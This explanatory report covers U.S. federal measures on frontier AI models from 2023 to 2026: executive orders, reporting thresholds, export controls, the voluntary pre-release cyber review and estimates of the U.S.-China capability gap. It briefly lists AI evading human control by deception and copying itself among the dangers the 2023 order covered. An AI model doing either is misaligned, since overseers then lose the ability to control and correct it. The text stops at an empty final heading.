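# U.S. federal rules for frontier AI models and the aim of protecting American leadership

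## Who makes the rules for frontier models, and how they changed from 2023 to 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No U.S. federal statute requires developers to get permission before training or releasing one. Federal policy consists of presidential orders, a voluntary pre-release review, export controls on the chips used to train the models, and promises that company leaders have signed at the White House. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump both defended their measures partly as a way to protect the country's lead over foreign rivals. In October 2023, Biden required developers to report to the government, and Trump ended that requirement in January 2025. In June 2026, Trump's administration began asking developers to voluntarily provide early access to their models.

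### Why a frontier model is hard to regulate

Most product regulation starts from a known use. A drug regulator checks whether a drug works for a named disease, and an aviation regulator checks whether an aircraft is fit to fly. A frontier model has no single use to check. The same model can write a company's accounting software and search it for security flaws, which can help a defender or a thief, depending on who runs the search. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens early oversight of such models to the controls governments already place on sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses.

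Developers also cannot tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, and people learn the model's abilities by testing it. A poor test can miss a dangerous ability. The product keeps changing after release. The developer updates it, customers connect it to new tools, and anyone who holds the weights can train it further and remove its safeguards. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot recall it. There is also a risk before any sale, because a thief who copies the weights from a developer's servers has the whole product.

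Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model". AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), part of an online archive of AI policy documents, gives the conditions. The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), and be usable in many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control by deception. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model, because the definition was based on its underlying abilities.

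### What each legal instrument can compel

Congress can pass statutes that place new duties on private companies and set penalties for breaking them, and only a later statute or a court can undo those statutes. It has passed no such law on the release of frontier models, but two older statutes are important here. One of them, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department require a licence before goods or technology leave the country. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

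The other is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president steer industry toward defence needs. Under the act, the Commerce Department wrote in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, the president may demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, but the threat of prison for its officers is more serious.

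Agencies write rules under powers that a statute gives them. An agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule, which is legally binding on private companies. This takes months at least, and companies don't have to comply until the final rule takes effect. Biden's reporting rule was proposed but never finalized, so it never bound any company.

An executive order is quicker to issue than a statute, but weaker. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) describes it as a directive that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action, citing the president's authority to do so. A president can sign one in an afternoon, and a successor can cancel it just as quickly. It can reach a private company only by directing an official to use a power that Congress has already granted. Most of Executive Order 14110 told agencies to write guidelines and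 commission studies, but its reporting section invoked the Defense Production Act, which allowed the government to require reports from companies.

Trump's order of 29 September 2026 on terminology is a small example of the limits of executive orders. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that it gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Agencies have to adopt the term, but companies can still call their products whatever they like. Congress's definition of artificial intelligence, which Counsel Stack's *Definitions* gives with its legal history, remains law until Congress changes it.

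A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment. If it advertises a commitment that it is not keeping, the Federal Trade Commission might in principle treat the claim as deceptive, but the government has no general power to make the company keep it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, has voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements do not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer. A company faces no legal penalty for refusing such an agreement, but refusal may still hurt its business, because the government is also a large customer and decides on export licences.

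### The bodies involved

No federal agency has the statutory job of approving AI models. The work falls to bodies that Congress or a president set up for other purposes, plus a few newer ones:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, collects foreign signals intelligence and protects national security networks. Its director designates "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.
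- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, tests models by agreement with their developers.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, runs export controls and drafted the 2024 reporting rule.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks. Its binding directives apply to civilian agencies and have no force over AI companies.
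- The Treasury has the lead on a clearinghouse through which government and industry are to coordinate the finding and repair of software flaws.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, in the White House, advises the president on science and coordinates AI policy.
- The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates federal policy on it.
- The National Security Council staff, under the national security adviser, coordinates defence and intelligence policy.
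- The Office of Management and Budget oversees federal spending and sets the terms on which agencies buy and use AI.
- The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others.

NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) identifies Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as the head of the Force. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to it (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

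In 2023 Biden put the Commerce Department in charge of the reporting system. The order Trump signed in June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instead puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the review and has them consult Commerce. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, toward AI security, such as protecting models and other systems from attack.

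### The reporting rule of 2023

Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to. A company cannot know before training how dangerous a model will be, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy until Commerce set technical criteria. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, such as individual additions or multiplications. No publicly known model had used that many when Biden signed the order. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

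Owners of large computing clusters also had to report. The order covered any cluster in a single data centre with internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs achieve only part of the maximum, and at 40 percent the same run would take 29 days. The rule therefore covered clusters that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month.

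A developer above the threshold owed the government several kinds of information, which the order in AGORA sets out:

- its current and planned training activities, and how it protected them against sophisticated intruders
- who owned and who held the model's weights, and the physical and digital security around them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous or faulty behaviour, and whatever the company had done in response

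NIST was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found and exploited software flaws, could influence real or virtual events, or might copy itself. Cluster owners had to report the location and total computing power of each site. The reporting section gave the government no power to stop anything, so a company whose tests came out badly had to report the results but could then release the model without waiting for a reply.

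On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. On 11 September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register, with quarterly reports on what a company had done in the quarter and what it planned for the following six months. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven reports with nothing new in them, which would have taken nearly two years. BIS would have treated the answers as confidential.

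BIS's legal argument for the proposed reporting duty rested partly on the need to keep up with other countries. The Defense Production Act concerns industry's ability to support the national defence, so BIS had to show that chatbot developers were relevant to that ability. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already building AI models into their products, and that the defence industry would need dual-use foundation models "to remain internationally competitive". To help the industry compete, BIS argued, the government had to know which models existed, how reliable they were and how well their owners guarded them. BIS also wanted warning of what adversaries might do with such models.

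Critics objected to the thresholds. In a filing with the bureau, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, opposed using computing power as the trigger (Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). The obvious weakness of a computing threshold is that it measures the computation used in training rather than what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers get the same ability from fewer operations, and a smaller model with specialised training in hacking could stay under the threshold while a larger, harmless one crossed it. The advantage is that a company knows the number before training starts, and an outsider can estimate it from the hardware. A test of abilities measures what matters, but it can't be run until the model is built. Biden's order tried to combine the two approaches by defining the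 models by their abilities and using a computing threshold as an interim trigger.

### Revocation and the orders that followed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through an order that also cancelled many of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Legal summaries often merge the two. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, for example, credits the second order with revoking the earlier administration's AI policies. According to the annotations in Counsel Stack, the first order revoked 14110 itself, and the second dealt with what agencies had done under it. White House officials were to review all of those actions, and agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new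 policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. An agency that could not finish immediately was to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

Once the order was revoked, companies no longer had to report training runs, share red-team results or register large clusters under it. BIS had never finalized its quarterly reporting rule, so the new administration had no binding regulation to repeal. If BIS had finalized the rule in 2024, repealing it would normally have required a new proposal and another round of comments. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act. Congress renews the act's main powers for limited periods, and while they are in force a president can order the same reports again. The revocation also did not by itself end the testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, because those companies had agreed to them voluntarily.

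Executive Order 14179 also called for an action plan within 180 days, and the White House published it in July 2025. According to the administration's web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan sets out policy but puts no duty on any company. Trump signed three orders alongside it: one to speed up permits for data centres, one to promote exports of American AI, and one to keep what he calls "woke AI" out of federal purchasing. In December 2025 he signed another, against state AI laws.

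Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 brought the government back to examining models before release. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order. Unlike under Biden's order, developers can choose whether to take part, and the text rules out using the section on frontier models to create a licence. Three days later Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells defence and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced models faster. In August the administration finished the review framework, which sets out how developers give the government early access. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration had not published the text as of September. On 29 September, the same day as the order on terminology, company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,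 which The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes as voluntary.

### Federal measures in force in early October 2026

The table covers federal measures up to 4 October 2026 that affect frontier models or the chips and data centres used to build and run them. "Presidential authority" means the president's general power to direct the executive branch.

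| Measure | Date | Legal basis | Whom it binds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on advanced chips | October 2022, amended since | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Anyone exporting or re-exporting controlled items | Civil and criminal fines; up to 20 years in prison |
| NIST testing agreements | From August 2024 | Consent of each company | Companies that sign | None |
| Executive Order 14179 (AI leadership) | 23 January 2025 | Presidential authority | Federal agencies | None |
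| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | No one; guides agencies | None |
| Executive Order 14318 (data centre permits) | 23 July 2025 | Presidential authority | Federal agencies | None |
| Executive Order 14319 ("woke AI") | 23 July 2025 | Presidential authority over purchasing | Federal agencies; vendors through their contracts | Loss of the contract |
| Executive Order 14320 (AI exports programme) | 23 July 2025 | Presidential authority | Federal agencies | None |
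| Executive Order 14365 (state AI laws) | 11 December 2025 | Presidential authority | Federal agencies | None for companies; states risk lawsuits and loss of some federal funds |
| Executive Order 14409 (security and model review) | 2 June 2026 | Presidential authority | Federal agencies | None |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | 5 June 2026 | Presidential authority | Defence and intelligence agencies | None |
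| Review framework for covered frontier models | August 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | No one; developers may take part | None in the order; framework text not public |
| Order on the term "Super Intelligence" | 29 September 2026 | Presidential authority | Federal agencies | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary agreement | No one by law; companies that signed have made promises | None in law |
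| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October 2026 | Presidential announcement | No company; coordinates federal officials | None |

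## What official documents mean by American leadership

Trump's orders and plans on AI describe being ahead of other countries mainly with the words "lead", "dominance" and "win". Neither of the two main orders defines these terms. To judge whether a rule protects the lead, one must first decide what the country leads in and by how much.

### The wording of the purpose clauses

An executive order usually opens with a purpose clause, which gives the president's reasons, and a policy clause, which sets the goal. Neither gives a company or a citizen a right to sue, but officials use both to guide how they carry out the rest of the order.

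Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), treats leadership as something the country already has and could lose. The verbs in its purpose clause are "maintain", "solidify" and "retain". Its policy clause is stronger, committing the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order names no rival country. It takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a statute but does not define dominance, even though three White House advisers had to use dominance as the test when they reviewed what agencies had done under Biden's order. An adviser who took the word to mean the fastest possible development could have struck out a guideline on safety testing, while one who took it to mean that foreign buyers trust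 American products could have kept it.

Six months later, in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the same three advisers wrote that the country was in a race "to achieve global dominance", which suggests that it did not have dominance yet. They compared the contest to the space race and wrote that the United States and its allies had to win it. The plan's introduction names no finish for AI comparable to the crewed Moon landing, and a company that releases the best model can lose its lead within a month. Trump's own statement at the front of the plan sets the most ambitious goal, "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

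Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register in June 2026, is milder. Trump wrote that the United States "continues to lead the world" in AI because of its industry's talent and the government's refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Much of the case against binding rules depends on the second reason, which is a claim about cause and effect. The word "dominance" appears once, in a sentence about cybersecurity, and not in the policy clause. The stated policy is to promote innovation and security together by hardening computer systems, protecting American intellectual property from adversaries and cultivating advanced capabilities. Security is therefore one of the policy's two main goals, whereas in January 2025 national security was one of the ends that dominance was supposed to serve.

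The White House's fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has no legal force and stays closer to the language of 2025. It calls for the country to remain "the global leader" and to continue "to dominate globally". It also describes the order as balancing innovation and national security, which implies that the two can conflict, whereas in the order itself Trump presented security and dominance as growing together.

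### Six things a country can lead in

The official texts use the same few words for at least six different advantages:

- Having the best models. The plan's first goal is "the most powerful AI systems in the world". Testers usually compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks.
- Having the most computing power, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. In its online summary of the plan, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration put the United States first in data centre construction, hardware performance and models. It also warned that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid.
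- Using AI most widely at home. The advisers who wrote the plan thought the bottleneck was slow adoption, especially in large organisations and in sectors such as health care, more than any shortage of models.
- Holding the largest share of foreign markets. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said in a statement from the White House (2025) that the plan would ensure the world "continues to run on American technology".
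- Setting standards. Some standards come out of negotiations in international bodies. Others arise because so many people build on one product that everyone else has to be compatible with it.
- Having a military advantage. The plan tells the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to compare, regularly, how far American and rival security services have adopted AI tools.

The plan links several of these in one sentence, predicting that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. The web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* has the same sentence with "security benefits" instead of military ones. The prediction can fail at each step. For example, a country may have the most companies and chips while programmers abroad prefer a free model from somewhere else. The administration asked for separate measurements.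 According to NIST, CAISI's tasks include assessing the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition.

Chinese open-weight models show how a country can lead in one respect and fall behind in another. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already used these models widely because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. The investigators found no American open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. Much of the use was hard to track, so nobody has a firm figure for the Chinese share. The chairmen compared the situation to the earlier use of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural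 carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked.

When an American company builds a product on a free Chinese model, AI adoption in the United States rises, but American developers lose a customer. This can happen even while the best American models are well ahead, so policymakers who looked only at those models would miss the change.

A model can also come close to matching another that was trained with far more computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 6.6 × 10^25 operations, though it marks the figure as speculative. Its estimate for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, is 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as much. On Epoch's combined scale of ability, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, so Moonshot had nearly matched GPT-5 within five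 months of its release. Moonshot could use methods that others had worked out in the meantime, and distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, may explain part of the progress of Chinese models.

### Three ways a rule can protect the lead

Officials defend rules as protecting the lead on three different grounds, each with its own assumption about what the lead depends on.

One view is that the government protects the lead by not slowing American developers. Trump defended the repeal of Biden's order this way, and the clause in Executive Order 14409 that rules out a licence follows the same reasoning. This view assumes that rules take time or money developers would otherwise use to build better models or win more customers. How much a given rule takes is an empirical question. A form that takes an engineer a week to fill in and a six-month wait for approval are both burdens,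 but only the wait could plausibly change who is ahead.

The government can also deny technology to rivals. Export controls on chips do this, and so would measures against distillation. The plan's online summary refers to "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment". Denial works only if the rival cannot buy, copy or build a substitute soon. It cannot improve American models, so any gain comes entirely from holding the rival back.

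The last ground is security, meaning the protection of American models from theft and American networks from attack. Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns networks. The reasoning is that a lead in models does little good if a foreign intelligence service can copy the weights, or if attackers can use AI to break into hospitals and banks faster than defenders can fix the flaws. A rule that makes developers guard their weights also keeps those weights from rivals, as an export control does, but it belongs under security because it applies to the American company's own servers rather than to what crosses the border.

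A measure can strengthen American leadership in one respect and weaken it in another. If American companies may not sell a chip in China, a Chinese manufacturer can win the sale. A security test before release takes some of the developer's time, even when the test is voluntary. The conflict is hardest to resolve for open-weight models. In its plan, the White House said they have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and research, and it promised a supportive environment for them. But anyone in the world can download them, including the adversaries the same administration wants to stop from free-riding.

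### How a gap in scores becomes a gap in months

Nearly all published measurements of the U.S. lead over China compare model quality. Researchers like to express the gap in months because a difference in benchmark points means little to most people.

The simpler way to convert points into months is to divide by the average pace of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a model 3.5 points below the best one is 3.5 ÷ 14 = 0.25 years behind, or about three months.

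The other way is to look up dates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, to find the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led the table with 368. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, two days old, with 323 points and a lag of 177 days. Ergo came out after the House report. It reduces the shortage of American open-weight models but does not end it, since the best Chinese one is still about three months ahead.

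The lag depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Counting from then, the lag was 52 days. The October date is better for comparing countries, because a Chinese company had the model by then, whether or not outsiders could download it.

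The two methods can give quite different answers. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap equals almost seven months. One reason for the difference is that the frontier rises in jumps. A strong new proprietary model widens the gap in points as soon as it appears, but does not change when earlier models passed the open-weight one.

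The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, is 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, then more than eight months old, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. Some errors probably affect all models alike and cancel out in a comparison, so the gap may be more certain than either score, but a change of a month or so in these figures could easily be noise.

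### What the tests of Chinese models found

The U.S. government's own tests have tended to show a larger lead. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI used a statistical model that comes from the scoring of school exams. Each AI model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

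p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties together from the models' successes and failures, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then rescaled the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek's model 800. This 460-point lead means roughly 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

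DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek's model scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44 and 78. Answers to public tests can leak into training data, and developers can tune their models for well-known tests. Developers also choose which results to publish, while CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones.

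CAISI is not neutral, since its parent agency describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership. But its next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was less favorable to American developers. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, matched the general ability of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and the cyber ability of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

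Cyber ability matters most for Executive Order 14409 because it determines which models fall under the review. The evidence on how far open-weight models trail the frontier in this area is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, measured a gap of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In October, one measurement in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

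Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how much the size of the American lead can depend on the task. Moonshot considered it comparable to the best American models, according to senior fellow Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. By Raschka's general measure, it was 95 days behind at launch. The British and American governments tested its hacking ability together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark on which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

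| Source | Date | Model tested | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
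| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 |

The best public Chinese models appear to have been three to eight months behind the best public American ones in 2026. The table is not evidence that the gap steadily narrowed, because its rows come from different tests. Raschka's figures use one index throughout, and they go up and down. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The United States clearly leads on this count, but it is more doubtful that it has the "unchallenged" dominance of Trump's statement. When Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October, Willison noted that another Artificial Analysis index placed it second in the world, with 55 points to 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

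### What the figures leave out

All these comparisons use publicly available models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. An American or Chinese laboratory may have a much stronger model in internal use. The lead that matters for military purposes, or for using AI to build better AI, could therefore be larger or smaller than three to eight months. Release decisions also distort the measurement. If an American developer holds back a finished model for 30 days so that the government can examine it, a Chinese model that later matches it will appear 30 days closer, although neither company's abilities have changed.

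Several of the figures compare open-weight models with proprietary ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States, because Chinese companies have proprietary models too. This made little difference in the spring of 2026, because the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored higher on Epoch's index than Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba offers only through its servers. It would matter a great deal if the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, since the open-weight gap would then widen even if China was catching up.

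The figures also leave out price. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability, and found the Chinese model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its costs ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A company that wants to sort invoices or answer routine customer emails can use either model, so it has little reason to pay double for Claude because it is three months ahead.

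## Government review of models before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before any outside organisation gets them. The review can affect the U.S. lead over China because researchers measure that lead from release dates, and a review can delay a release. Twelve days earlier, Trump called off the signing of a previous version because he thought it might harm that lead.

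### From the May draft to the signed order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), traces the order to that announcement. Banks and other institutions were also worried. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from three developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first to beat China.

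Officials drafted an order with a 90-day review period. Trump was due to sign it in the Oval Office on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled a few hours beforehand. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Scheduling may also have been a reason. Some of the unnamed people cited in *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), from the trade publication Nextgov, said that several chief executives could not attend.

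The executive order Trump signed on 2 June cut the May draft's 90 days to 30. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* treats this as the most substantial change. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the assessment that the two texts were otherwise almost the same, and that this was surprising after what Trump had said.

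Cutting the review period from 90 days to 30 met most of Trump's objection if he feared delay. By Sebastian Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the American frontier in early December, so a 90-day hold on a finished model would have been about as long as the whole American lead in public models. A 30-day hold is about a third of that lead. If Trump feared that review would grow into a system of permits, the shorter period changes little, because the offices, the tests and the list of covered models stay the same. The commentator in the LessWrong post shared this second concern and called the order a mistake because of it.

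### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a way of testing models and a framework for getting access to them. They had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. The section assigns duties only to officials.

Clause 3(a) calls for a classified benchmarking process "to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". Officials use it to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The text in the Federal Register gives no numerical threshold or example of a task, and hacking is the only ability it mentions. Biden's 2023 order also covered help with biological and chemical weapons. A model that could design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside Trump's definition.

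The NSA's director has the decisive role, though the order's wording is ambiguous. "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" follows a passage about determining the threshold, so on a strict reading the director sets the threshold and the order does not state who applies it to a particular model. Most readers assume the director does both. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the director decides which models the review covers, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for giving one official both jobs. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own model's results.

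Clause 3(b) describes the voluntary framework, under which developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. They could also give the government access to a covered model, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against leaks by insiders, and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, the law firm Latham & Watkins advises developers of models with significant cyber abilities to expect that they will need to ask, because the benchmarks are classified and developers cannot determine for themselves whether a model is covered.

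News reports often get the timing of the access wrong. The government has access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Scientific American changed this to 30 days before companies release their models "more widely", and several reports say "before release". The Congressional Research Service keeps the order's wording. Under the order, a model would be released first to the partners and later to everybody else, with no limit on the time between the two releases. The public could therefore wait three months for a model even if everyone kept to the 30 days.

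The partner stage gives defenders a head start. A model that can find flaws in a water utility's software is as useful to an attacker as to the utility, so the utility benefits from having the model a few weeks earlier if it uses that time to repair the flaws it finds. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. For the head start to work, the list of partners has to be long enough to include the people who run vulnerable systems, but each addition makes a leak more likely. The order does not define "trusted partner" or give criteria for choosing one.

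Clause 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for any compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" that developers would have to meet before they build a model, publish it or share it with others. But the clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves all powers that agencies already have by statute, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used against two Anthropic models ten days after the signing.

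Under Section 5, the order also creates no right that a person or company could enforce in court. If agencies kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not use the order to sue them for exceeding the 30 days. The review has no pass or fail result, and the order does not specify what agencies may do with their findings or what happens if they want more time.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

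Section 2(d) told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days. The White House (2026) announced it as Gold Eagle. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, dates the announcement to 14 July, which was twelve days after the deadline. The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, which was already operating by then, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Without coordination, ten companies that scan the same open-source program may each find the same flaw and send ten reports to one overworked maintainer. Gold Eagle is meant to divide up the scanning, check that reported flaws are real, rank them and get patches to the people who run the software. Taking part is voluntary. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, described the work as "cementing American AI dominance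 for generations to come", although its direct effect is to protect American networks. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for it in the 2027 budget, and that sensitive data about models and threats could attract attackers once collected in federal systems.

### The Commerce Department's testing agreements

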